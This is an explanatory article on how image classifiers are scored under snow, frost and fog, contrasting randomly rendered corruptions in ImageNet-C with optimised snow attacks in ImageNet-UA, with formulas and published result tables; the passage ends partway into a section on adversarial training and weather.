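# Robustness of image classifiers to snow and similar weather corruptions

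## Two meanings of robustness: average case and worst case

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture one label, such as "school bus" or "stop sign", from a fixed list. Most are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. Snow, fog and frost make classifiers less accurate, partly because flakes hide parts of the object and fog reduces its contrast. Cars and roadside cameras have to work in such weather, so researchers add artificial snow to ordinary photographs, count the errors, and look for training methods that reduce them. Whether a method has worked depends a good deal on what "robust" means, because researchers use the word for two different scores, which can differ by 90 percentage points on the same network.

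The network receives a picture as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Its layers turn these numbers into features, which are intermediate measurements of the picture, and the last layer turns the features into one score per class, called a logit. A fixed formula converts the logits into probabilities, and the class with the highest logit is the answer. Logits are useful for studying snow because they change before the answer does. For example, snowfall might shrink the lead of "bus" over "tram" from six points to one without changing the label.

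The usual measure of a classifier f is its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images it labels correctly. This is written P[f(x) = y], where the image x and its true label y come from the same distribution D as the training examples. High clean accuracy is therefore evidence mainly about further images from D. Distribution shift occurs when the images in use come from a different distribution. Snow is a simple kind of shift because it changes an image's appearance but not its correct label.

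### An average and a minimum

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, proposed to score classifiers under such shifts by averaging. Let C be a collection of alterations, or corruptions, each with a probability that roughly matches how often it occurs in the world. Corruption robustness is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\Big],$$

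the average accuracy on images altered by a random draw from C. The draw ignores the classifier: the same snow falls whichever network will see the picture. Their benchmark ImageNet-C, which includes rendered snow, frost and fog, estimates this average.

Adversarial robustness puts a hostile choice in place of the random draw, and so one must first fix what the attacker may do. A threat model N assigns to every image x a set N(x) of altered versions from which the attacker may choose. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, define it so that the set always contains x itself, which means that accuracy under attack can never exceed clean accuracy. An image counts as correct only if the classifier gets every version in its set right:

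$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\min_{x'\in N(x)}\mathbf{1}\{f(x')=y\}\Big].$$

The bracket is 1 if the classifier labels the worst version correctly and 0 if it does not. The order of the minimum and the average matters. Hendrycks and Dietterich put the minimum outside the average in their formula, which taken literally describes adding the same disturbance to every image. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, take the minimum separately for each image, as attack benchmarks do.

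Suppose a photograph of a bus can be overlaid with any of ten snow patterns, and a classifier answers "bus" under nine of them and "tram" under the tenth. If the pattern is drawn at random, the classifier is right nine times in ten, so its corruption robustness on this photograph is 90%. An attacker choosing from the same ten patterns would always pick the tenth, so the same classifier's adversarial robustness is 0%.

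Over a whole test set, the gap between average and worst-case accuracy depends on how the failures cluster. If each of 100 photographs has one fatal pattern out of ten, average accuracy is 90% and worst-case accuracy is 0%. If ten photographs fail under every pattern and the other ninety never fail, both are 90%, so average accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two cases. Random testing is also poor at finding rare failures. Ten independent draws would include the bus photograph's fatal pattern only about 65% of the time, and if only one pattern in a million were fatal, they would almost never include it.

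Real networks come close to the extreme version of this example. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) tested an ordinarily trained network with 94.38% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They made 100 randomly changed versions of each test image, never moving any colour value by more than 8/255 (about 3% of its range), and accuracy averaged 91.31%. When they searched for the most harmful change within the same limits, accuracy fell to 1.25%. For 79% of the images, the network classified at least 99% of the random versions correctly, so the changes that cause errors are usually a small fraction of those allowed, even though the search nearly always finds one.

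If the random alterations and the attacker's alterations come from the same set, worst-case accuracy cannot be higher than average accuracy. This ordering is not guaranteed when the sets differ. For example, a network's accuracy under the worst 3% colour change sets neither an upper nor a lower bound on its average accuracy in snow, and only experiments can show whether the two are correlated.

### Small changes: ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls

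Most work on adversarial robustness uses threat models unrelated to weather. The attacker adds a number δᵢ to each colour value of the image, and a limit ε keeps the additions small. *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) describes the common ways of setting this limit. An ℓ∞ ball lets each value change by up to ε, independently of the others. An ℓ2 ball limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, √(Σδᵢ²), to ε, so the attacker can make a few large changes or many tiny ones.

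*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) uses typical attack sizes for CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 for ℓ∞ and ε = 0.5 for ℓ2. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. Within the ℓ2 limit, an attacker can change every value by about 0.009, a little over two of the 255 brightness steps, or change a single value by half its range.

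Snow does not fit in either ball. A white flake one pixel wide on a black background changes three colour values from 0 to 1. That change is about 32 times the ℓ∞ limit, and its Euclidean length of 1.73 is more than three times the ℓ2 limit, yet a person would hardly notice the flake. Distances in pixel values generally match human perception poorly, and people can still recognise an object through changes that these balls exclude.

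### Projected gradient descent

The minimum in the definition of adversarial robustness is taken over too many images to check one by one. The standard way to search them is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the basis of both attack and defence. PGD uses the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. Ordinary training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's internal numbers, called weights. PGD keeps those weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. The steps for an ℓ∞ ball are as follows.

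1. Start from the clean image plus a random change inside the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the colour values, which gives for each value the direction that raises the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed step α in its direction.
4. Project back into the ball: wherever a value now lies further than ε from the original, return it to the limit.
5. Repeat from the second step a set number of times and keep the final image.

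In symbols, one round is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{N(x)}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big),$$

where L is the loss, θ stands for the weights and Π is the projection.

PGD finds a bad image but is not guaranteed to find the worst one. Accuracy measured under PGD is therefore an upper limit on the true adversarial robustness, and a weaker search makes the network look more robust. On one defended CIFAR-10 network, Mądry and colleagues measured 56.1% accuracy against a single large step, 50.0% against seven PGD steps and 45.8% against twenty. When they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images, it reached nearly the same loss each time, and they conjectured that no other method using only gradients would do much better. In 2025, Dai and colleagues nonetheless used AutoAttack, a bundle of several attack algorithms, for their main ℓ2 and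 ℓ∞ results.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training uses the attack as a source of training examples. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big],$$

where S is the set of allowed changes, for instance an ℓ∞ ball. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the trainer's. In practice the trainer takes a batch of images, runs PGD on each against the network as it currently stands, updates the weights to lower the loss on the resulting images, and moves on to the next batch. With seven PGD steps, every update needs about eight gradient computations where ordinary training needs one.

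Adversarial training works against the attack it trains on, but it lowers accuracy on clean images. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training. With adversarial training, its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under the twenty-step attack. Network size also mattered, since some of the very small networks they trained against PGD ended up giving every image the same label. Robey and colleagues compared several kinds of training on CIFAR-10, and some of their results are directly relevant to the difference between average and worst case.

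| Training | Clean accuracy | Average over random changes | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38 | 91.31 | 1.25 |
| On randomly changed images | 94.21 | 91.15 | 1.08 |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 84.38 | 84.15 | 47.07 |

Training on random changes did not improve worst-case accuracy. Adversarial training raised it by 46 points and cut the gap between clean and randomly changed images from three points to 0.2. But its clean accuracy was ten points lower, so on random changes it was still seven points less accurate than the ordinary network. Someone who cares about average-case accuracy would keep the ordinary network. The random changes here are faint pixel noise, not snow. Snow lowers an undefended network's accuracy by far more than three points, which leaves adversarial training more room to help. Still, a smaller drop in accuracy does not by itself mean higher accuracy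 on the changed images, and it is easy to report the first as if it were the second.

Robey and colleagues blame the loss of clean accuracy on a worst-case objective that gives rare and common changes equal weight. The thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) draws the same contrast, describing average-case training as accurate but brittle and adversarial training as robust but conservative.

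Adversarial training guarantees protection only within its threat model. If the alterations used in training include every alteration possible at test time, the loss under attack cannot exceed the worst-case loss over the training alterations. The attack used in training is called the source attack, and an attack that the network meets only at test time is called an unseen attack. Snow is an unseen attack for a network trained on an ℓ∞ ball, so the guarantee does not cover it. Variation regularisation adds a training penalty that aims to extend protection beyond the threat model.

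### Fine-tuning

Training from scratch begins with random weights, while fine-tuning begins with the weights of an already trained network, the starting model, and continues for a shorter time on new images or against a new attack. In their 2025 experiments, Dai and colleagues trained for 100 epochs (passes through the training images) initially and for 10 in each round of fine-tuning.

A short round of fine-tuning against a new attack can reduce robustness to the attack used in the original training. One of Dai and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, trained against ℓ2 changes, had 69.7% accuracy under an ℓ2 attack and 2.08% under StAdv, an attack that bends the image. Fine-tuning on StAdv alone raised accuracy under StAdv to 54.5% but lowered accuracy under the ℓ2 attack to 45.45%. To capture such trade-offs, Dai and colleagues also report union accuracy, the share of test images that a network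 classifies correctly under every attack in a list. The fine-tuned network's union accuracy for these two attacks was 41.05%, lower than its accuracy under either one, because it classified some images correctly under only one of the attacks.

### Datasets and attacks

CIFAR-10 holds small colour photographs in ten classes, such as ship and frog. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes. ImageNet is a far larger collection of photographs, with 1,000 classes in its standard version. ImageNette is a subset with ten of those classes. CURE-TSR contains images of traffic signs, some photographed and some computer-generated, under graded conditions that include snow.

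Comparisons between datasets need care because the network often changes along with the images. In their 2025 experiments, Dai and colleagues used a wide 28-layer network for both CIFAR datasets and a ResNet-18, a smaller standard design, for ImageNette. If a method helps on CIFAR but fails on ImageNette, or the reverse, the cause may be the images or the network.

Researchers usually test a snow attack alongside others that have nothing to do with weather:

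- StAdv, from Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, shifts pixels along a smooth field of small displacements and so warps the picture without repainting it.
- ReColor, the attack of Laidlaw and Feizi, applies one colour-changing function to the whole image, so that all pixels of the same red turn into the same new shade.
- JPEG alters the image in the compressed form that JPEG files use and then decodes it.
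- Elastic is an adaptation of StAdv for larger images, with extra smoothing of the displacements.
- Gabor covers the picture with a striped, textured noise.
- Pixel averages the colours within square blocks, with a separately chosen strength for each block.
- Wood overlays concentric rings like the grain of a plank.
- Glitch greys the image, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colour channels within each bar.
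- Kaleidoscope lays coloured polygons over the image and tunes their fill and their edges.

The last seven and a snow attack form the core of ImageNet-UA, the benchmark of Kaufmann and colleagues. All eight use PGD to adjust the settings of a distortion, such as the brightness of individual snowflakes, whereas the classic attacks use it to adjust colour values. The limit ε then applies to those settings, so an ε for Snow can't be compared directly with an ε for Wood or for an ℓ∞ ball. Kaufmann and colleagues chose three strengths for each attack and checked with human viewers that the pictures kept their meaning at medium strength.

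## Snow drawn at random and snow chosen by an adversary

Most published snow scores for image classifiers come from one of two programs. ImageNet-C adds randomly generated snow to a photograph without regard to the classifier. The snow attack in ImageNet-UA also starts with random flakes, but then adjusts their brightness until a particular classifier makes a mistake. The two programs also draw flakes differently and score classifiers on different scales.

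### How ImageNet-C renders snow

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions, each at five severities, to the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. This produced 3.75 million images (Orhan and Lake, 2019, *Improving the robustness of ImageNet classifiers using elements of human visual cognition*). Snow, frost, fog and brightness form the weather group. The images are available as saved files, so everyone who downloads them tests on the same snow. The files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so each snowy image also has slight compression damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions, and supply four others, such as spatter on the lens, for tuning a method.

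Their paper describes snow only as "a visually obstructive form of precipitation", so in practice the code defines the corruption. YAMLE, a Python library for machine learning, includes an adapted copy of that code, which works as follows.

1. Draw one random number per pixel from a normal distribution. This is the snow layer.
2. Cut out the centre of the layer and enlarge it to full size, so that each number grows into a small blob.
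3. Set every value below a threshold to zero. The remaining blobs are the flakes.
4. Blur the layer in one direction, at an angle drawn at random from a 90-degree range. The flakes become streaks.
5. Whiten the photograph by mixing it with a brighter, greyer copy of itself.
6. Add the snow layer, add it again turned upside down, and cut off any colour value above 1.

Only the noise and the angle are random. The severity fixes everything else, with these settings for ImageNet-sized pictures:

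| Severity | Noise mean | Noise spread | Enlargement | Threshold | Blur radius | Blur spread | Weight of original photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.5 | 10 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.5 | 12 | 4 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 4 | 0.9 | 12 | 8 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 4.5 | 0.85 | 12 | 8 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 0.85 | 12 | 12 | 0.55 |

Each severity level therefore combines several settings. About 9% of the raw noise values exceed the threshold at severity 1, 12% at severity 3 and 16% at severities 2, 4 and 5, though enlarging the noise smooths it and lowers these shares somewhat. Severities 2 and 4 turn about the same share of the noise into snow, but the flakes at severity 4 are larger, and they are brighter because a value has to reach 0.85 instead of 0.5 to survive. The flakes at severity 5 are smaller and more numerous than at severity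 4, because roughly 8,000 noise values cover a 224-pixel picture instead of 2,500.

The whitening step may do as much damage as the flakes. If w is the weight in the last column and g the pixel's grey value, the code replaces each colour value x with

$$w\,x+(1-w)\max(x,\;1.5\,g+0.5).$$

At severity 5, a black pixel rises to 0.225, and every grey pixel brighter than about 0.63 becomes pure white before any flakes are added. At severity 1, that happens only above 0.82. This whitening alone can erase the outline of a white van on a pale road. It also fades colours, because it usually adds the same amount to red, green and blue.

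CIFAR-10-C, the version for 32-pixel pictures, has its own settings, so "severity 5" means something different there than on ImageNet. The weight of the original picture runs from 0.95 down to 0.8, so the heaviest CIFAR snow whitens a picture only as much as the lightest ImageNet snow. But the CIFAR blur reaches up to 14 pixels in each direction, which covers nearly the full width of the picture.

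Even on the same dataset, the snow varies with the software used to render it. YAMLE replaces the original motion blur with its own. MMDetection's *Corruption Benchmarking* describes a version that changes both motion blur and snow to avoid a library that runs only on Linux. For comparing a new network with published scores, the saved files are therefore better than freshly rendered snow.

The code generates fog with the diamond-square algorithm, a method for drawing random clouds and landscapes. The algorithm starts from the corners of a square, sets the midpoint to their average plus a random offset, and repeats this on smaller and smaller squares with smaller and smaller offsets. The code then adds the resulting cloud to the photograph and scales the sum back down, which reduces the photograph's own contrast to 40% at severity 1 and 25% at severity 5. For frost, the code overlays a random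 piece of one of several pictures of ice, at 0.4 of its brightness for severity 1 and 0.75 for severity 5. It also dims the photograph, to 0.6 of its brightness at severity 5.

### Corruption error

ImageNet-C papers seldom report plain accuracy in snow. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to average over corruptions of unequal difficulty, so they divided each network's errors by those of AlexNet, an early and much less accurate network. Let e_s(f, c) be the share of images a network f gets wrong under corruption c at severity s. The corruption error is

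$$\mathrm{CE}(f,c)=\frac{e_1(f,c)+e_2(f,c)+\dots+e_5(f,c)}{e_1(A,c)+e_2(A,c)+\dots+e_5(A,c)},$$

where A is AlexNet. Papers usually give it as a percentage. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the plain average of the 15 values, and lower is better for both.

As an invented example, suppose AlexNet misclassifies 70, 85, 85, 90 and 95% of snow images at the five severities, and a newer network misclassifies 45, 65, 65, 75 and 80%. The error rates sum to 425 and 330, so the newer network's snow CE is 330/425, or 78%. Its average accuracy in snow is 34%, which can't be calculated from the snow CE without AlexNet's errors. Because snow is one of 15 corruptions, cutting the snow CE by 15 points would lower the mCE by one point, and the mCE can improve without any progress on snow.

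A network can also have a low CE simply because it makes fewer errors on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a relative CE, which subtracts each network's clean error from its error at every severity before dividing. If the two networks in the example have the real clean error rates of AlexNet (43.5%) and ResNet-50 (23.9%), a standard 50-layer network, the relative snow CE is (330 − 119.5)/(425 − 217.5), or 101%. The newer network makes far fewer mistakes in snow, but it loses slightly more accuracy than AlexNet when snow is added.

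The real averages look much like that. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7% and a relative mCE of 105%. From this Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet, and that most of the improvement came from better accuracy overall. Their weather scores, for networks trained only on clean ImageNet photographs, are now history but still serve as reference points:

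| Network (2019 results) | Clean error | Snow CE | Frost CE | Fog CE | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8 | 101 | 103 | 97 | 104.4 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 92 | 91 | 84 | 93.5 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 89 | 86 | 75 | 88.9 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8 | 80 | 78 | 69 | 81.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 86 | 84 | 78 | 84.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 78 | 75 | 66 | 76.7 |

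From AlexNet to ResNet-50, clean error fell by 45%, error in fog by 34% and error in snow by only 22%. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the features inside a network, lowered VGG-19's snow corruption error (CE) by nine points and its clean error by less than two. Two years later, *The Many Faces* (Hendrycks, 2021) reported a snow CE of 69 for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger image collection.

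### How the snow attack works

The ImageNet-UA paper has two quite different versions, from 2019 and 2023. In both, the attacker controls the brightness of individual flakes. Kaufmann and colleagues took the idea for the attack from ImageNet-C but rebuilt the snow so that gradients could pass through it. The threshold in ImageNet-C hinders a gradient search because a blob just below it doesn't appear in the image, so the gradient doesn't show what effect brightening the blob would have.

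The 2023 attack starts with a grid that is zero except at a small number of random positions. A filter turns each non-zero entry into a flake, and the entry's value sets the flake's intensity. Projected gradient descent then adjusts these values. The attacker cannot move or reshape the flakes, but can brighten one that hides an informative detail and fade another almost to nothing. For ImageNet, the search takes 100 steps of size 0.1. The attacker has full access to the network, and the defender may not block gradients or train on the attacks used in the test.

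The attack's strength is set by a limit on the Euclidean length of δ, the list of flake intensities, so that ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε. Kaufmann and colleagues set ε to 10 for low distortion, 15 for medium and 25 for high. At medium distortion, the squared intensities can add up to at most 225, which allows 225 flakes of intensity 1 or 900 of intensity 0.5. Low distortion allows 100 flakes of intensity 1, and high distortion allows 625. For CIFAR-10 the levels are 3, 4 and 5, with 20 steps of size 0.2, so "medium snow" is again a different test on each dataset.

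The benchmark score, Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy or UA2, is the average accuracy under the eight core attacks:

$$\mathrm{UA2}=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{A}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_A,f).$$

Each distortion level has its own score, and UA2 without a label refers to the medium level. Snow makes up an eighth of the score. The fog attack, which optimises the random offsets of the diamond-square algorithm, is one of 11 extra attacks that do not count towards it. ImageNet-UA has no frost attack. It covers little weather because its purpose is to test classifiers against attacks that a developer did not foresee, and snow is one example.

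The 2019 version used 100 of the ImageNet classes and scored networks by a ratio. For each attack, Kaufmann and colleagues chose six strengths and measured the accuracy that adversarial training against the attack itself could reach at each one. They called this accuracy ATA. A network's Unforeseen Attack Robustness is then

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A,M)=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)},$$

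multiplied by 100. A score of 100 would mean that network M does as well against snow it has never seen as networks trained on the snow attack. For snow the six strengths were 0.0625, 0.125, 0.25, 2, 4 and 8, according to Kang, Sun and colleagues, in *advex-uar*, the code repository of the 2019 version. The corresponding ATA values were 84.0, 81.1, 77.7, 65.6, 59.5 and 41.2%.

Kang and colleagues chose the strengths so that each attack would be about as hard as a matching ℓ∞ attack, but for snow this did not hold at the highest strength. Training against the strongest ℓ∞ attack gave 12.9% accuracy, while training against the strongest snow attack gave 41.2%. The 2019 and 2023 values of ε are also not directly comparable, because in 2019 the range of flake settings that the search could explore did not depend on ε. The 2019 tests also pushed each image towards one randomly chosen wrong class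 over 200 steps, whereas the 2023 formula uses only the correct label. Pushing towards a single wrong class is a narrower task and would tend to leave accuracy higher.

### Scores under the snow attack

In 2019, an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 had a snow UAR of 11.9. Multiplying by the ATA values gives an average accuracy of about 8% over the six strengths, compared with 94.2% on clean images from the 100 classes. AugMix, which trains on mixtures of several simple random alterations of each picture, raised the snow UAR to 24.7, or about 17% accuracy. Training on about a billion photographs raised a larger network's score from 12.4 to 20.3. Kaufmann and colleagues report that adversarial training on ℓ2 changes substantially improved the scores for every attack except fog.

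The 2023 results are for all 1,000 classes and medium distortion:

| Network | Adversarial training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under snow attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 76.1 | 0.1 |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix | None | 78.6 | 3.0 |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 54.5 | 15.6 |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ2, 5 | 56.1 | 15.4 |
| ViT-base | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 76.8 | 27.1 |
| ConvNeXt-base | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 76.1 | 30.2 |
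| Swin-base | None | 85.3 | 4.3 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-huge | None | 86.3 | 0.7 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | None | 86.1 | 14.2 |

(CutMix is a training method that pastes patches of one photograph into another. ViT, ConvNeXt and Swin are newer network designs, and DINOv2 is a model that first trained on a very large collection of unlabelled images.)

Adversarial training on small pixel changes clearly also helps against this attack. It raises ResNet-50's score by about 15 points but lowers its clean accuracy by 20 or more. The adversarially trained ConvNeXt-base has the same clean accuracy as the ordinary ResNet-50 and scores 30 points higher under the attack, though part of that difference may be due to the network's design. The best network in the table still fails on seven images in ten.

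I would not take DINOv2's 14.2% under the snow attack as evidence of real robustness, because that attack relies on PGD, which apparently misses changes that would fool this model. Under small ℓ∞ changes (4/255), ordinary PGD left DINOv2 with 15.3% accuracy, while two stronger gradient attacks from AutoAttack left it with 0.0%. The same two attacks lowered an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only from 38.9% to 33.8%. Kaufmann and colleagues tried these stronger attacks only on ℓ∞ changes.

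### The same flakes with and without optimisation

An experiment by Kaufmann and colleagues partly separates the damage caused by the choice of flakes from the damage caused by the snow itself. They measured accuracy on 1,000 test images under the attack's snow before any optimisation, under snow optimised against a different network, and under snow optimised against the network being tested.

| Network | Clean | Random flakes | Flakes optimised against other networks | Flakes optimised against this network |
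|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.2 | 74.8 | 29.2 to 38.1 | 3.1 |
| ViT-small | 78.5 | 78.6 | 44.2 to 55.5 | 0.8 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-tiny | 82.1 | 81.4 | 63.6 to 65.2 | 0.6 |
| Swin-small, adversarially trained | 71.1 | 71.7 | 45.0 to 48.4 | 3.4 |

Random flakes change no network's accuracy by as much as one point. Optimised flakes reduce accuracy to almost zero, with ConvNeXt-V2-tiny falling from 81.4% to 0.6%. This drop may overstate what an adversary adds, because the two kinds of snow may also differ in brightness. The optimiser can use the whole brightness budget, and if the random flakes start out fainter, some of the drop is due to heavier snow rather than to the adversary's careful choice of flakes.

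Snow optimised against another network helps to separate the two effects. It is produced by the same optimiser with the same budget, but is not fitted to the network under test. ConvNeXt-V2-tiny still classifies about 64% of these pictures correctly. Of the 81 points it loses to snow optimised against itself, at least 63 are therefore due to flakes chosen for its own weaknesses, and at most 18 to heavier snow or to weaknesses it shares with other networks. By contrast, ResNet-50 loses 37 to 46 points to snow optimised against other networks, and another 26 to 35 when the snow is fitted to it.

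The adversarially trained Swin-small does no better than the ordinary ResNet-50 under snow chosen against it, although adversarial training made a large difference in the benchmark results above. The two experiments evidently used different settings, because the ordinary ResNet-50 averages 13.2% over the eight attacks here and 1.6% in the benchmark. Scores are therefore comparable only within each table, and it is unclear whether Swin-small's result reflects the network or the settings.

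The random flakes in this experiment are also a far milder test than ImageNet-C. ResNet-50's snow CE of 78 on ImageNet-C means that its average error in snow is 78% of AlexNet's. AlexNet misclassifies 43.5% of clean pictures and presumably more in snow, so ResNet-50's average error in ImageNet-C snow must be at least 0.78 × 43.5, or about 34%. That is ten points worse than on clean pictures, and probably a good deal more. The attack's random snow, which leaves out the optimisation, raises the same kind of network's error by only 0.4 points.

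### Networks that pass one test and fail the other

Every ordinarily trained network in the last table withstands random snow but fails under the attack. The reverse is also possible, because ImageNet-C and ImageNet-UA use different sets of snow patterns. For example, a network that ignores small bright spots could withstand any choice of flakes but fail at severity 5 of ImageNet-C, where the whitening wipes out the bright parts of the picture.

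No network in the 2023 results is that extreme, but rankings do reverse. Kaufmann and colleagues compared six ResNet-50 models on ImageNet-C and on the eight attacks, with and without optimisation. (DeepAugment and Mixup, like AugMix, train on randomly altered or blended pictures.)

| Training | mCE on ImageNet-C (lower is better) | Accuracy, unoptimised attacks | Accuracy, optimised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
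| Ordinary | 76.7 | 55.2 | 1.6 |
| AugMix | 65.7 | 59.1 | 3.5 |
| DeepAugment | 61.1 | 60.2 | 3.0 |
| Mixup | 69.2 | 59.9 | 4.8 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 89.0 | 43.2 | 13.9 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 85.1 | 40.6 | 10.0 |

The adversarially trained models are the worst of the six on ImageNet-C and on the unoptimised attacks, and the best on the optimised ones. The two benchmarks therefore rank DeepAugment and ℓ2 training in opposite orders. These figures average over all corruptions and all attacks, so they do not settle the matter for snow alone. AugMix, DeepAugment and Mixup all beat ordinary training in every column, though only slightly in the last, so gaining one kind of robustness does not always mean losing the other.

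Other methods also affect the two kinds of robustness differently. Orhan and Lake gave a ResNet-50 a memory of its training images and had it label each new picture by a vote among the most similar stored images. One version kept 17% accuracy against small pixel changes designed for the network without the memory, but only 0.1% when the attacker knew about the memory. The memory did not improve scores on ImageNet-C, but using features that rely more on object shape and less on texture did.

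An example in the other direction comes from ImageNet-P, a companion benchmark by Hendrycks and Dietterich that measures stability. Each test sequence has more than 30 frames, in which snow or another disturbance changes gradually, and the score depends on how often the network's label flips from one frame to the next. On a small version of this benchmark, a defence called adversarial logit pairing cut flips by 41% relative to the comparison model, although other researchers had already broken that defence with stronger attacks. A training method can evidently fail as an adversarial defence and still help against disturbances that nobody has optimised.

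### Is optimised snow still natural?

People can still recognise the objects in most pictures with optimised snow. Kaufmann and colleagues had four people label each attacked picture, drawn from 200 ImageNet classes, and took the majority vote. The raters chose the right label for 90.0% of the pictures with optimised snow, compared with 95.4% of clean ones, and marked 3.2% as corrupted or ambiguous. Hidden objects therefore cannot explain why a classifier gets only 0.1% of such pictures right. Because the raters judged the objects rather than the weather, their answers do not show whether the flakes looked like a plausible snowfall.

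The best evidence that adversarial snow can look natural comes from a related task, estimating how things move between video frames. *Attacking Motion Estimation with Adversarial Snow* (Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn, 2022) renders photorealistic flakes that move realistically through the three-dimensional scene. The optimised snow severely disturbed the motion estimates while remaining indistinguishable from ordinary snow. This result does not necessarily extend to the simpler flakes of ImageNet-UA, which have no depth or movement.

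A snow pattern can look natural and still be unlikely. If each of 200 flakes is equally likely to be bright or faint, any one combination turns up about once in 10⁶⁰ snowfalls. Many combinations may be harmful, so the chance of meeting one is higher than that, but random search suggests that it is still low. When Kaufmann and colleagues replaced the gradient search with a randomised grid search that made 1,000 tries per image, average accuracy over the eight attacks was 74.1%, against 7.2% with gradients. The optimised patterns are therefore mostly irrelevant to a car driving through ordinary weather, but they matter if someone can control what the camera sees, or if one wants to know whether the network relies on details that a few flakes could hide.

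ImageNet-C draws its snow at random, without regard to the classifier, but this does not make the snow realistic. The benchmark's definition of robustness weights corruptions by how often they occur, yet its score counts the five severities equally, as if heavy snow were as common as light snow. The whitening formula is a stylised approximation of a winter scene, and how well the benchmark predicts accuracy on photographs of real snow has to be tested separately.

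Whether robustness to one carries over to the other may also depend on the task. *Distracting Downpour* (Schmalfuss, 2023) extended the motion attack to rain and fog, and found that methods that resisted small pixel changes well were particularly vulnerable to optimised weather. In the ImageNet-UA results, by contrast, adversarial training on small pixel changes raised accuracy under optimised snow. The findings do not contradict each other, because the tasks and the snow both differ, but they are a reason not to assume a general rule. *Distracting Downpour* also found that training with unoptimised weather made motion estimation more robust to weather effects, with almost no extra overhead.

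### One word, several scales

The ordinarily trained ResNet-50 now has four snow scores, all correct:

| Test | Score | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C snow | 78 | Errors over five severities, as a percentage of AlexNet's. Lower is better. |
| Snow attack, 2019 | 11.9 | Accuracy over six strengths, as a percentage of what training on the attack achieves. Higher is better. |
| Snow attack, 2023, medium | 0.1 | Percentage of pictures classified correctly. Higher is better. |
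| Attack's snow without optimisation, 2023 | 74.8 | Percentage of pictures classified correctly. Higher is better. |

The 78 and the 74.8 measure different things, though a reader who met them in separate papers might well miss this. A higher number is better on one measure and worse on the other, and the snow differs greatly in strength. Converting the scores to plain accuracy would make higher better for both, but the flakes, the number of classes and the attacker's budget would still differ. CURE-TSR, with its graded snow over traffic signs, adds another scale. When Dai and colleagues give snow scores for networks trained with a regularisation penalty, they mean accuracy under a snow attack, so a gain or loss of a few points is not direct evidence of robustness to ImageNet-C snow, let alone to real snow in front of a camera.

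## Whether adversarial training with small pixel changes helps under weather

Adversarial training on small pixel changes raises accuracy under the snow attack, but published results disagree on whether it also helps in randomly drawn snow. On CIFAR-10, training with a weak enough attack raises accuracy by about four points in snow and seven in frost. The gain in snow disappears at the attack strengths researchers usually train with, and accuracy in fog falls at every strength tested. Results on ImageNet are weaker, and accuracy in fog sometimes drops severely. Averages over all 15 corruptions tend to obscure these differences because a large gain in noise can offset a large loss in fog.

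### Why the two kinds of robustness might go together

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that adversarial examples and errors on randomly corrupted images have the same cause. If they are right, a method that reduces one should usually reduce the other.

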